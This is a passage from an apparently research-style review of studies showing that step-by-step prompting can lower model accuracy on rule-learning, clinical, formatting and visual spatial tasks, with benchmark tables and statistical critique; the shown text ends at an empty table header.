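### Tasks where written steps do harm

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) took six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words, and tested whether models do too. The models were clearly less accurate or learned more slowly on three of the six. One of these, recognising faces, uses images; the other two use text.

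In the first text task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules about which letter may come after which, then had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the new strings did, and the rest had one letter changed. Across 4,400 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% with direct answers to 64.4% with written steps, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3 Opus lost 8.0 points and Llama 3.1 70B lost 8.8, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. The paper's most quoted figure, a loss of 36.3 points, does not measure the effect of an instruction, because it compares direct answers from GPT-4o with answers from o1-preview, a different model trained to reason.

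The second text task was to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the group for eight of the ten vehicles, and the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. Answering directly, GPT-4o learned the whole list in an average of 2.9 passes. With written steps it needed 12.5, and often had not finished when the test ended after 15. It kept reasoning from the general rule and stayed at about eight out of ten, although the correct answers for the two exceptions were already in its context. When Liu and colleagues told it explicitly to match the licence plates, the disadvantage disappeared. The harm therefore came from how the model reasoned, which a more specific instruction could change.

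The analogy with people did not hold on every task. On one set of sentences, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging whether two statements contradicted each other rose from about 53% to 94%, though Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell 5 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points when choosing the best of four apartments from long lists of features. People find this hard because they cannot remember all the features, but a model has the whole list in its prompt.

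Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments directly on later models. The closest follow-up is *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 16 models on nine datasets in which the model must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Direct answers were on average 5.1 points more accurate than step-by-step ones. The relative gap was widest on symbolic puzzles, such as completing patterns in a grid. On two datasets, the researchers varied the number of examples, and the gap grew as they added more.

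These tasks differ from the symbolic tasks on which the earlier studies found large gains. Arithmetic and word sorting only require a model to apply familiar rules, but here it has to discover the rule first. When Zheng and colleagues tested the two abilities separately on two of the datasets, models were consistently worse at stating the rule than at applying one they had been given. A model that writes down a wrong rule may then follow it to a wrong answer, whereas if it had answered directly, it might have picked up the pattern without stating it.

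Longer text between the examples and the answer also lowered accuracy. In one experiment, the researchers had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, and accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. In another, they moved the model's own reasoning ahead of the examples, so that the answer immediately followed the examples. Accuracy recovered substantially but remained below that of direct answers.

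### Medical records and formatting rules

Two other studies from 2025 found that the instruction lowered accuracy on more everyday text tasks. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real medical records and consultations, such as extracting diagnoses from notes. With the step-by-step instruction, 82 of the models scored lower, and the other 13 improved by at most 2.2 points. GPT-4o's average score fell by 3.5 points, and weaker models generally lost more.

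The losses were larger where the reasoning was longer. Wu and colleagues compared both prompts on the same records, so the difficulty of the longer cases cannot fully explain this. But some of the loss may come from badly formed answers, because the scores mix several measures, including strict ones that require a model to return every detail of an event in the right structure. For one analysis, the researchers kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time with written steps, which implies that others did not.

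Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, measured how well models follow explicit constraints, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. On IFEval, a set of 541 such requests, the instruction to reason lowered the score of all but one of the models they prompted this way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%. The researchers read the responses and found that reasoning helped with some constraints, such as producing valid JSON (a structured data format) or using a rare letter six times. In other cases, the model planned the content but failed to meet a simple limit, or added a helpful comment that broke a rule.

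The strongest models lost little accuracy in both studies, but GPT-4o lost 23 points in the letter-string task. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 2 there, because it was close to guessing from the start. A more capable model may be better at keeping to a format while it reasons but no better at putting a hidden pattern into words.

Some of the difficulty persists in newer models. On *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B scored lower with its built-in reasoning mode on than off when the prompt contained one example. This is only indirect evidence about prompting, because the mode uses trained reasoning rather than an instruction.

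### Detailed instructions for planning experiments

Spelling out the steps might work better than "think step by step". Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried this on a simulated chemistry problem. The model had to identify a reaction's mechanism from 20 possibilities. In each of five rounds, it chose the starting concentrations for an experiment, and a program returned noisy measurements and a score for how well each mechanism fitted all the data so far.

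The standard prompt already included instructions to track plausible mechanisms and consider how they would differ under a proposed experiment. The more detailed prompt listed four steps: update beliefs from the data, identify how the remaining mechanisms differ, design an experiment that exposes the difference, and predict what each mechanism would produce. The study therefore compared general and specific instructions to reason, and had no direct-answer condition.

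GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the written reasoning on each step from 0 to 2. Both were also among the ten models studied, so the researchers excluded the grades that either gave to its own reasoning. Nine of the ten models received both prompts, and the average grade for prediction was higher with the four-step prompt for all nine. Grades for experiment design changed less and did not rise for every model. The change in how often the true mechanism ranked first after five rounds ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points across the models, and all nine confidence intervals included zero. Any of the models could have had a modest gain or a modest loss, so the data do not show that the two prompts work equally well.

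Kuroki and colleagues' definition of accuracy helps to explain the result. They count a run as correct if the true mechanism fits the collected data best, whatever the model concludes. Better written predictions can raise this score only if they lead the model to choose more informative experiments. In one run under the standard prompt, a model correctly identified the mechanisms it had to tell apart, but then proposed adding some of the reaction's product, which did not bear directly on the difference between them.

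## Does the instruction help or hurt on spatial tasks?

The effect depends largely on whether the task includes an image. On questions about images, the instruction usually lowers accuracy by a few percentage points in models with public weights and makes little difference in OpenAI's models. On spatial puzzles written as text, models do far better when they reason at length, but the clearest evidence for that comes from switching a model's trained reasoning on and off, not from adding an instruction to the prompt.

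A vision-language model has a component that converts images into a sequence of inputs, which the language model processes alongside text. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* that language reduces continuous positions to a few categories, such as "left of" or "behind". Whoever writes a puzzle as text has already made that reduction, and the text gives every position the model needs. With a photograph, the model has to work out the positions itself, so misreading the image can make a written step wrong before any reasoning starts.

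### Thirteen benchmarks under two system prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) compares models with and without the instruction on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. Some questions are about where objects are in a single photograph, and others require the model to judge depth, follow movement or combine several views of a scene.

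Both system prompts began by describing the model as a spatial-reasoning assistant that solves the user's question. The step-by-step version also instructed the model to write its thinking and its final answer in separate pairs of tags. The base version added nothing, so it did not ask for the answer alone, and the output limit of 32,768 tokens left ample room for reasoning. The study therefore compares asking for reasoning with not asking for it, and a model may have reasoned in both conditions.

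Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an instruction-tuned model, averaged 62.68% with the base prompt and 59.68% with the instruction, a loss of three points. The instruction lowered accuracy on 11 of the 13 benchmarks, most on the three-dimensional part of CV-Bench, where it fell from 83.78% to 76.09%. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on 3DSRBench and 0.6 on MMSI-Bench. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, although 3DSRBench has about 5,200 questions and the smallest set has 150. Because the instruction helped on 3DSRBench, weighting by question count would shrink the loss to a little under two points.

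The next table gives the 13-benchmark averages for this model and 11 others.

| Model | Base prompt | With the instruction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.52% | 55.95% | −2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.68% | 59.68% | −3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.11% | 64.50% | −2.61 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.81% | 42.23% | −0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.39% | 61.91% | −4.48 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.33% | 37.18% | −1.15 |
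| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.35% | 62.26% | −3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 65.05% | 65.55% | +0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.40% | 67.79% | +0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 69.65% | 69.00% | −0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.78% | 69.86% | +0.08 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.86% | 60.63% | −1.23 |

All seven models with public weights lost accuracy, by an average of 2.5 points. Kancheti and colleagues put the average loss at 3%. The two smallest losses mean little because both models scored close to the 38.83% expected from random guessing. LLaVA-1.6-7B was at that level under both prompts, and InternVL3-8B was about four points above it.

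InternVL3.5-38B had the largest loss, which probably includes some failures to give a usable answer. With the instruction, its score on MMSI-Bench fell from 30.6% to 12.7%. Most of the other models that Kancheti and colleagues tested scored around 25% on the same questions with a blank image, so a model that only reasoned badly should have scored about twice as high as InternVL3.5-38B. The model's score on MindCube, a test that combines several views, fell by almost 16 points. Those two benchmarks account for more than half of its average loss.

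With the instruction, the OpenAI models' average scores changed by between −1.23 and +0.50 points. GPT-4o's average changed little because its gains and losses on individual benchmarks largely offset each other. It gained 4.3 points on SAT, which involves motion and interaction, and lost 3.7 on MindCube. Overall, it did better with the instruction on seven benchmarks and worse on five. The GPT-5 models are trained to reason and may do so before replying whatever the system prompt contains, so a difference near zero does not mean that reasoning itself has no effect on them.

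### Reasoning-trained models without their reasoning prompts

Kancheti and colleagues also tested eight reasoning-trained models with public weights, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the step-by-step condition, they gave each model the reasoning prompt from its own training, because a generic prompt could lower its score.

| Model | Base prompt | Own reasoning prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
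| GThinker | 39.38% | 62.52% | +23.14 |
| Vision-G1 | 62.85% | 63.26% | +0.41 |
| ThinkLite | 62.74% | 62.61% | −0.13 |
| Vision-R1 | 59.60% | 58.86% | −0.74 |
| R1-Onevision | 47.84% | 46.88% | −0.96 |
| VL-Rethinker | 62.18% | 60.99% | −1.19 |
| TreeVGR | 62.60% | 61.11% | −1.49 |
| ViGoRL | 62.52% | 60.68% | −1.84 |

Six of the eight scored higher when the prompt did not ask for reasoning, but by less than two points each. GThinker is the exception because its output broke down under the base prompt. In one case it wrote blank lines until it reached the token limit. Its score of 39.38% therefore doesn't measure how well it judges space without written steps.

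Leaving GThinker out, the reasoning prompts lowered these models' scores by an average of 0.85 points, compared with three points for the backbone. The training may have made their written reasoning less harmful, or they may have kept reasoning under the base prompt, which would also make the two conditions more alike. With their own reasoning prompts, only one of the eight models beat the backbone's 62.68% without the instruction, but six beat its 59.68% with it, so whether the training seems to have helped depends on which backbone score is used for comparison.

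Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a newer reasoning-trained model, also averaged about the same with both prompts, scoring 66.07% with the base prompt and 65.43% with the reasoning prompt. The changes on individual benchmarks were again larger. The reasoning prompt lowered its score on BLINK, a set of visual perception tasks, by 7.6 points and raised its score on SpatialBench by 5.0.

### A blank image and a "cannot determine" option

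To test whether the models used the images at all, Kancheti and colleagues replaced every image with a plain grey one. With the original answer options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about as well as guessing under both prompts. Most of the reasoning-trained models did somewhat better than guessing, with Vision-G1 reaching 44.46%, so it must have been possible to infer some answers from the wording of the questions and options.

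The researchers then added the option "Cannot determine from the image" and counted it as the only correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.41% of the time with the base prompt but 43.4% with the instruction. The rates for the reasoning-trained models ranged from 5.55% (GThinker) to 47.73% (VL-Rethinker). In one response, ViGoRL described a cave entrance below some trees and gave coordinates for both, although the image was entirely grey.

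This 33-point fall shows that the instruction made Qwen2.5-VL-7B much more likely to give an answer it had no visual basis for, which is one possible reason for the losses on real images. The fall doesn't measure spatial accuracy, since a model that always chose "cannot determine" would score 100% on this test and fail on ordinary images.

Some of the prompts also discouraged the correct response. The standard prompt for OmniSpatial, one of the 13 benchmarks, tells the model to pick the most plausible option and never to reply that it has insufficient information. ViGoRL's reasoning prompt tells the model to select the most relevant option when the answer is unclear. The published scoring instructions may also have lowered scores, because they tell the judge model to record no answer when a response amounts to "Cannot determine". If Kancheti and colleagues kept that rule for this test, a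 model that wrote the phrase without the option's letter got no credit. These problems make the absolute scores hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-7B received the OmniSpatial prompt in both conditions, so that prompt is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them.

### Problems that most models can barely solve

*SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks that require imagining something the image does not show. Its 1,180 problems include rotating a stack of cubes, folding a flat pattern into a box, finding the cross-section of a solid and predicting how a set of gears will move. Programs generated most of the problems, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

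Wang and colleagues tested 27 models, but only 18 in both conditions. They left out models built for long reasoning and models that could not reliably reply with a single letter from the direct condition. This makes their baseline stricter than the one Kancheti and colleagues used. The table shows nine of the 18 models.

| Model | Direct answer | With the instruction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-Instruct | 32.37% | 23.90% | −8.47 |
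| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 29.58% | 21.36% | −8.22 |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 37.54% | 33.31% | −4.23 |
| Qwen-VL-max | 36.10% | 32.03% | −4.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.76% | 27.97% | −2.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.00% | 33.31% | −1.69 |
| GPT-4o | 30.76% | 31.10% | +0.34 |
| InternVL3-38B | 29.75% | 30.34% | +0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.86% | 32.54% | +5.68 |

Of the 18 models, 14 lost accuracy with the instruction, three gained and one stayed the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the instruction helps strong proprietary models and often harms models with public weights. Their figures support only part of this conclusion. Of the four proprietary models they tested with and without the instruction, Claude gained, GPT-4o barely changed, and Doubao and Qwen-VL-max each lost more than four points.

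All these scores are close to the 25.08% that random guessing would produce, while people with strong spatial backgrounds got 82.46% on a sample of the problems. That limits what the differences can show. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the problems and guesses on the rest:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × 0.25

For Kimi-VL-Instruct, a direct score of 32.37% implies that k is about 10%. The instruction lowers the score by 8.5 points, to slightly below chance, so k is effectively zero. By this measure, the model lost all of its ability beyond guessing. A model that starts at 30%, however, can lose only about five points before it too is guessing, no matter how badly the written steps mislead it. A small loss therefore does not show that the harm was mild, because the size of a loss depends heavily on where the model started.

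Kimi-VL-Instruct got 5% on counting cubes when told to reason, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Either its reasoning consistently led it to particular wrong options, or many of its responses had no readable answer. Guessing on that task would have raised its overall score by about two points. Wang and colleagues rescored Kimi-VL-Instruct and two other models with large overall losses, using a second answer-extraction rule. The losses changed by less than 1.2 points, which makes a simple scoring fault less likely but doesn't rule out responses that contained no answer.

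Chance also affects individual results. A model that guessed on all 1,180 problems would usually score between about 22.7% and 27.6%. Seven of the 18 models scored no higher than that with the instruction, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was within that range when it answered directly. Wang and colleagues report statistically significant losses for five models, with p-values from 0.019 to 0.048. With this many models, about one such result is likely to appear by chance, and none of the five losses would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. The overall split of 14 to three is better evidence. If the instruction were equally likely to help or hurt, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, though several of the models are closely related, so they aren't fully independent.

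The statistical evidence for Claude's gain is much stronger (p = 0.0007), but the gain depended on the prompt's wording. With a second version of the step-by-step prompt, Claude scored 28.31%, only 1.5 points above its direct score. The same change of wording lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy by 2.1 points, more than the 1.7 points it had lost by reasoning step by step instead of answering directly.

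### A large fall on 150 photographs

*SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,400 questions about cluttered real-world photographs, on topics such as depth, orientation, size and navigation. Models score well above chance on the multiple-choice version. The best model, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.93%, compared with 87.57% for people.

The researchers ran the step-by-step test on two models with only 150 questions, five from each of 30 types. InternVL3-78B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 62.00% to 59.33%, a net loss of four correct answers, which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 54.67% to 36.67%, a net loss of 27 correct answers. That drop is too large to attribute to the small sample, and it is several times the loss of any model in Kancheti and colleagues' averages.

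A follow-up test makes it harder to attribute Gemini's drop in accuracy to bad spatial judgement. Wasi and colleagues gave Gemini its own response and asked it to review the reasoning and correct any mistakes. Its accuracy rose to 57.33%, slightly above its score when answering directly. The first responses may have contained errors that the model could spot on a second look. They may also have contained sound reasoning but a badly formatted answer, since the prompt required the option's number inside one specific pair of tags. The same review lowered InternVL3-78B's accuracy to 56.67%.

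Wasi and colleagues also removed the answer options and had a judge model score free-form replies. InternVL3-78B again barely changed, from 31.33% to 30.67%. Gemini reportedly fell from 38.24% to 24.00%, but the baseline probably came from a smaller sample, so the comparison is not fair. No whole number of correct answers out of 150 gives 38.24%, but 13 out of 34 does.

The study reports that the instruction reliably helped in only one category, orientation, but the evidence for this is weak. Each category had 25 questions, so InternVL3-78B's four-point gains amount to one extra correct answer in each format. On multiple-choice orientation questions, Gemini fell from 56% to 24%.

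### Gains and losses within one benchmark

*LRR-Bench* (Kong, Duan and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly which image tasks benefit. It uses yes-or-no questions about synthetic images and Minecraft screenshots, with 200 questions per task, and compares direct answers with answers after reasoning. It reports a rescaled score, 2 × (accuracy − 50), which is set to zero when accuracy is below 50%. The table converts these scores back into accuracy and shows the gain from reasoning in percentage points.

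| Task | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | InternVL2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object in this part of the image? | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The same check for three pictures pasted into one image | +15 | +4 | +12.5 |
| The same check for three separate images | +19 | +3.5 | +12.5 |
| Which of two objects is in front? | −5 | −5.5 | +4 |
| Does the camera keep turning the same way? | −19 | −26.5 | +1 |
| Has the object moved between two views? | −2.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

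The gains are on tasks that divide naturally into parts. With the instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy on three separate images rose from 67% to 86%. A model can check these images one at a time, writing down whether the object in each is in the right place. Qwen2.5-VL-72B already got 94.5% right on a single image, so each written step was likely to be correct. The pattern in arithmetic is similar.

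In the camera task, the model sees four views from a rotating camera and has to decide whether the camera kept turning in the same direction. InternVL2.5-72B got 78.5% right when it answered directly and 52% after reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 74.5% to 55.5%. Guessing on 200 yes-or-no questions would usually score between about 43% and 57%, so after reasoning, both models scored within the range expected from chance.

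GPT-4o lost almost nothing on any of the six tasks, in line with its results on the 13 benchmarks and on SpatialViz-Bench. On some other LRR-Bench tasks, nearly every model was close to chance under both prompts, so those tasks cannot show whether reasoning helps. When the camera moved instead of turning, for instance, no model scored above 58%.

### Grid puzzles written as text

*SPaRC* (Kaesberg, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) introduces 1,000 puzzles in text form, so models don't have to read an image. The puzzles are modelled on the video game *The Witness*. The solver draws a line along the edges of a small grid from a start point to an end point. The line must satisfy every rule on the grid, such as passing through all the dots, separating stones of different colours or enclosing a region of a given shape. Models receive the grid as rows of symbols.

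People solved 98 of the 100 puzzles they were given. On the 500 test puzzles, OpenAI's reasoning-trained o4-mini solved 15.8%, and GPT-4.1, the best of three instruction-tuned models, solved 1.6%. Accuracy varied from 15.8% to 21.0% with the design of the prompt. The gap between o4-mini and GPT-4.1, like the gap between o1 and GPT-4o on the AIME exam, does not isolate the effect of reasoning. It also does not separate spatial ability from the ability to write down a legal route. More than half of o4-mini's answers were not valid paths, for example because the line was broken or ran through a cell instead of along its edge.

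Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, removed most of those errors by turning the same test puzzles into an interactive task called Spatial-Gym. The program shows the model the current grid and a list of legal moves, and the model chooses one move at a time. The researchers call this format "step-by-step", but it is unrelated to a step-by-step instruction. It changes how the model delivers its solution and doesn't specify how much the model reasons before each move. The format raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B from 0.8% to 4.0% but lowered that of the strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, from 21.6% to 16.0%.

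The summary of the 2026 study also reports that extended chain-of-thought reasoning was three to five times as accurate as "standard inference". For this comparison, described in an appendix, the researchers ran two Qwen 3 models with their built-in reasoning mode on and then off.

| Model and format | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B, whole path at once | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B, whole path at once | 1.4% | 5.2% |
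| Qwen 3 14B, one move at a time | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B, one move at a time | 2.2% | 10.6% |

The three- to fivefold advantage comes from the last two rows, where the models solved 51 puzzles instead of 17 and 53 instead of 11. These are differences of 6.8 and 8.4 percentage points. Trained reasoning clearly helped, but the ratios are large partly because the models solved so few puzzles without it.

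The message accompanying every move said the model could think step by step before naming its choice, so the experiment also does not compare an instruction with a direct answer. Models with the reasoning mode off could write out their working, but they lacked the trained habit of doing so at length. Qwen 3 32B still did no better than a program that picked legal moves at random, which solved 2.4% of the puzzles. A program that always took the shortest route to the end point and ignored the other rules solved 6.4%.

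A small training experiment in the same study comes closer to testing an instruction. The researchers required Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, to write its reasoning inside tags before every move. It solved 2.6% of the puzzles, and 3.6% after reinforcement learning on the easier ones. The experiment had no direct-answer condition, so we don't know how much the requirement helped, but it cannot have added more than 2.6 percentage points. A model this small might fail whatever the prompt, and an instruction may help much more on easier puzzles. Sprague and colleagues, for example, found large gains on symbolic tasks that included finding the shortest path through a network.

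Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model, solved 10.2% of the same puzzles when given the grid as text, about as many as the text-only Qwen 3 32B. When the researchers replaced the text grid with a picture, while still giving the current position and legal moves as text, the model solved 2.8%. On the easiest puzzles, its accuracy fell from about 35% to about 12%.

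## Why can written steps lower accuracy on questions about images?

A model that writes out steps has to describe the image in words, and it then tends to take its answer from that description. If the description is wrong, the model can miss a question it would have got right by answering directly. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, tested this explanation on 15 vision-language models with public weights and six closed models available only through an online service.

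Every question in the main tests had two options. For a direct answer, Zhang began the model's reply with "Answer: (" and recorded which option letter the model rated as more probable, before it could write any reasoning. For a step-by-step answer, Zhang put "Let's think step by step." at the start of the reply rather than in a system prompt, let the model write up to 512 tokens, and then recorded the letter in the same way. The study's seven main instruction-tuned models, none larger than about 8 billion parameters, wrote an average of 51 to 218 tokens.

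### Extra text, format or a forgotten image

Zhang compared the two conditions on 2,850 questions, using these seven models and one reasoning-trained model. Written steps significantly lowered accuracy for six of the eight models, by 1.4 to 9.2 percentage points, and raised it for one by 2.5 points. The table lists four possible causes and the test of each.

| Possible cause | Test | Change in accuracy |
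|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens before the answer | Replace the reasoning with equally long text about the history of paper, then end the model's turn | −2.3 to +0.7 points from direct answers |
| Format of the exchange | Keep the real reasoning, but end the model's turn before asking for the answer | At most 0.4 points from ordinary written steps |
| Fading access to the image | Show the image again after the reasoning | 0 to +0.8 points from ordinary written steps |
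| Content of the reasoning | Replace the first statement about which shape is in front with a true one | +14.3 to +34.9 points from direct answers in five of six models |

Format can affect accuracy. One model lost 9.3 points when the text about paper came in the same turn as the answer, because the text made it favour one option letter. Ending the turn before the answer removed that loss but barely changed the loss from real reasoning. Only changing the content made a large difference to the loss from real reasoning.

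### Writing changes which visual cues count

To find out which image features the models relied on, Zhang drew scenes in which one shape partly covered another. Only the overlap reliably showed which shape was in front. The front shape was the larger one in half the scenes and the lower one in half. When answering directly, four of the seven main models named the lower shape as closer on 85% to 96% of the questions. This guess is often right for objects standing on the ground, but here it was right only half the time.

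Written steps weakened this shortcut in all 13 models that Zhang tested on these scenes, which helped some of the models that depended on it. InternVL3-8B's accuracy, for example, rose from 63.7% to 68.4%. But written steps could also weaken a useful cue. Qwen3-VL-32B, which relied strongly on the overlap, got 96.3% right when answering directly but only 90.3% with written steps.

Zhang also tracked how each model's preferred answer changed after each sentence, on questions it answered correctly without written steps but incorrectly with them. The correct option usually stayed ahead until one sentence, then fell behind and did not recover. In 69% to 89% of these cases, depending on the model, that sentence stated a spatial relation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra compared a sample of these sentences with the images and judged that 88% contradicted them. They judged the same of 9% of similar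 sentences from responses that ended in a correct answer. Zhang, the only person to check these judgments, agreed with the two models on 23 of 24 sentences.

Kancheti and colleagues similarly concluded from their blank-image test that models invent visual details from patterns in text. Zhang's results suggest that the correct information may still be present inside the model. In three models, a simple classifier recovered the true order of the shapes with 88% to 93% accuracy from the hidden state at the word that stated the relation. But another classifier, trained on hidden states from runs with a plain grey image, still reached 69% to 78%, so part of the signal came from the text. Zhang also tried pushing the hidden state towards the true order in one of these models, but this did not raise overall accuracy on a mixed set of questions.

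### The answer follows the sentence

Suppose a picture shows a hexagon partly covering a circle. Its twin has the same outlines in the same places, except that the two shapes have traded positions, so the circle now covers the hexagon. For the question "Is the hexagon in front of the circle?", the right answer is yes for the first picture and no for the twin. Zhang used such pairs to measure how much the image affects the answer:

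image effect = how often the model gives the first picture's right answer when shown that picture − how often it gives the same answer when shown the twin

A model that always follows the image has an image effect of 100 − 0 = 100 points, and one that ignores it has an image effect of 0. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, it got about 81% of these questions right, so its image effect was about 81 − 19 = 62 points.

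Zhang then had each model write its reasoning about the first picture, removed the concluding sentence, and replaced the picture with its twin, keeping the rest of the text the same.

| Model | Image effect, direct answer | Image effect, own reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.8 | 5.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 26.8 | 4.4 |
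| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.3 | 8.4 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.5 | 8.9 |

The first two models barely used the image even when answering directly, so their small declines mean little. The evidence comes from the other models, above all the last two. The image effect for a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, fell from 92.8 points to 0.1, but part of the drop came from conclusions left in the text. When Zhang also removed conclusions in the middle of sentences, the effect was 24.2 points.

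The test shows that the image has little influence once the model has written its reasoning, so a false sentence is likely to go uncorrected. This matters even though images are never swapped in ordinary use and following one's own reasoning is not a fault in itself. Zhang found the same in photographs. Mirroring 151 photographs reversed the right answer to questions about left and right. The average image effect was 69.6 points for direct answers but 3.4 with the models' own reasoning kept. The models had written 125 false statements about the original photographs, and they never used the image to override any of them. With pairs of real objects pasted onto photographic backgrounds, the average effect fell from 20.5 to 3.0 points.

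By contrast, when Zhang replaced the first statement about which shape was in front with a true one and let the model continue, five of six models did much better than when they answered directly. Deleting the statement barely helped, because the models then made new mistakes at a similar rate.

### A true sentence and a wrong conclusion

The sixth model, Molmo-7B-D, scored 12.3 points lower than with direct answers even after Zhang inserted a true statement. It often failed to apply the statement to the question. After the statement "F is in front of K", where F and K stand for the two shapes, the model answered 99.0% of questions correctly if they used the same wording, but only 17.1% if they asked the equivalent question "Is K behind F?" Across the seven models, a true statement led to a wrong answer on 29.5% of these reversed questions, but on only 2.4% of those that repeated the statement.

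Zhang sorted all 3,014 answers on the drawn scenes that were right directly but wrong with written steps:

| Last statement before the conclusion | Share of all lost answers | Qwen3-VL-8B | Molmo-7B-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 57% | 96% | 23% |
| True, but the model drew the wrong conclusion | 24% | 2% | 61% |
| No statement about which shape was in front | 20% | 2% | 16% |

The first two rows cover four in five losses. The model's tendency to follow its text has no separate row because this tendency turns a false statement into a wrong answer.

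These are shares of lost answers, not of the overall change in accuracy. Written steps also corrected 2,502 wrong answers on the same scenes, leaving a net loss of 512. Of that net loss, 397 came from one set of 431 images where the front shape was almost always the larger one. The models may have answered those questions correctly by picking the larger shape, without detecting the overlap. Most of the net loss on drawn scenes may therefore come from losing a shortcut that happened to work rather than from reading the images less accurately.

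### Working out the gain

Zhang's accounting rule combines the two kinds of error. Let D be the accuracy of direct answers, and W the share of questions on which the model's last written statement is true:

gain = (W − D) + A

A is the effect of drawing a conclusion from the statement. With two options, an answer that contradicts a true statement is wrong, and one that contradicts a false statement is right:

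A = (1 − W) × share of false statements contradicted − W × share of true statements contradicted

On the scenes with balanced cues, 93.0% of Molmo-7B-D's statements were true, but its answers contradicted about 21% of the true ones, which lowered its accuracy by about 19 points. Its answers also contradicted about 29% of the few false statements, which raised its accuracy by 2 points. The table compares Molmo-7B-D with two other models, counting only questions on which the model wrote which shape was in front. Zhang calculated the differences before rounding.

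| Model | D | W | W − D | A | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96.3% | 90.6% | −5.7 | −0.1 | −5.8 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 88.1% | 93.0% | +5.0 | −17.4 | −12.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 64.5% | 76.9% | +12.4 | −6.3 | +6.1 |

Qwen3-VL-32B lost accuracy because its descriptions of the scenes were less accurate than its direct answers. Molmo-7B-D's descriptions were more accurate than its direct answers, but it misused them. InternVL3-8B also misused some of its descriptions, but they were so much more accurate than its direct answers that it still gained accuracy.

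The sum is correct by construction, so it can help locate errors but isn't evidence for a theory. The correlation of 0.93 between W − D and the gain on drawn scenes is also less impressive than it looks, because both quantities depend on direct accuracy. When Zhang shuffled the written accuracies among the models, the correlation still averaged 0.72.

Depth questions about natural photographs are a better test, because A was close to zero there and W − D could predict the gain almost by itself. Across 13 combinations of model and benchmark, this prediction was off by 1.3 points on average, whereas predicting no change would have been off by 6.5 points. In 11 of the 13, the written statement was less accurate than the direct answer. But calculating W requires the model's responses and the correct answers, so users can apply the rule to explain a loss afterwards, not to decide in advance whether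 to add the instruction.

Zhang also tested 767 questions about photographs, including some on depth, height and direction. No model's overall accuracy changed significantly, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points on one set of depth questions, but rose by 8.6 on questions from 3DSRBench about which object was higher.

When a question has only two options, a false statement points directly to the one wrong answer. Zhang therefore added 1,200 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks that show several views of a scene. Written steps changed average accuracy across six models by −0.6 points on one benchmark and +0.1 on the other. When the last written claim was false, the answer still agreed with it about 88% to 96% of the time. But most of the models were close to guessing on these questions, so the small changes in accuracy are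 weak evidence about whether written steps would hurt a model that could do the task.

### Frontier closed models

The closed models got nearly everything right on the ordinary drawn scenes, so Zhang made 576 harder questions with thin overlaps, blur and distracting shapes. On a sample of 150 of these questions, Zhang kept the model's own reasoning and swapped the picture. The last column below shows the resulting image effect.

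| Model | Direct answer | With written steps | Image effect, own reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
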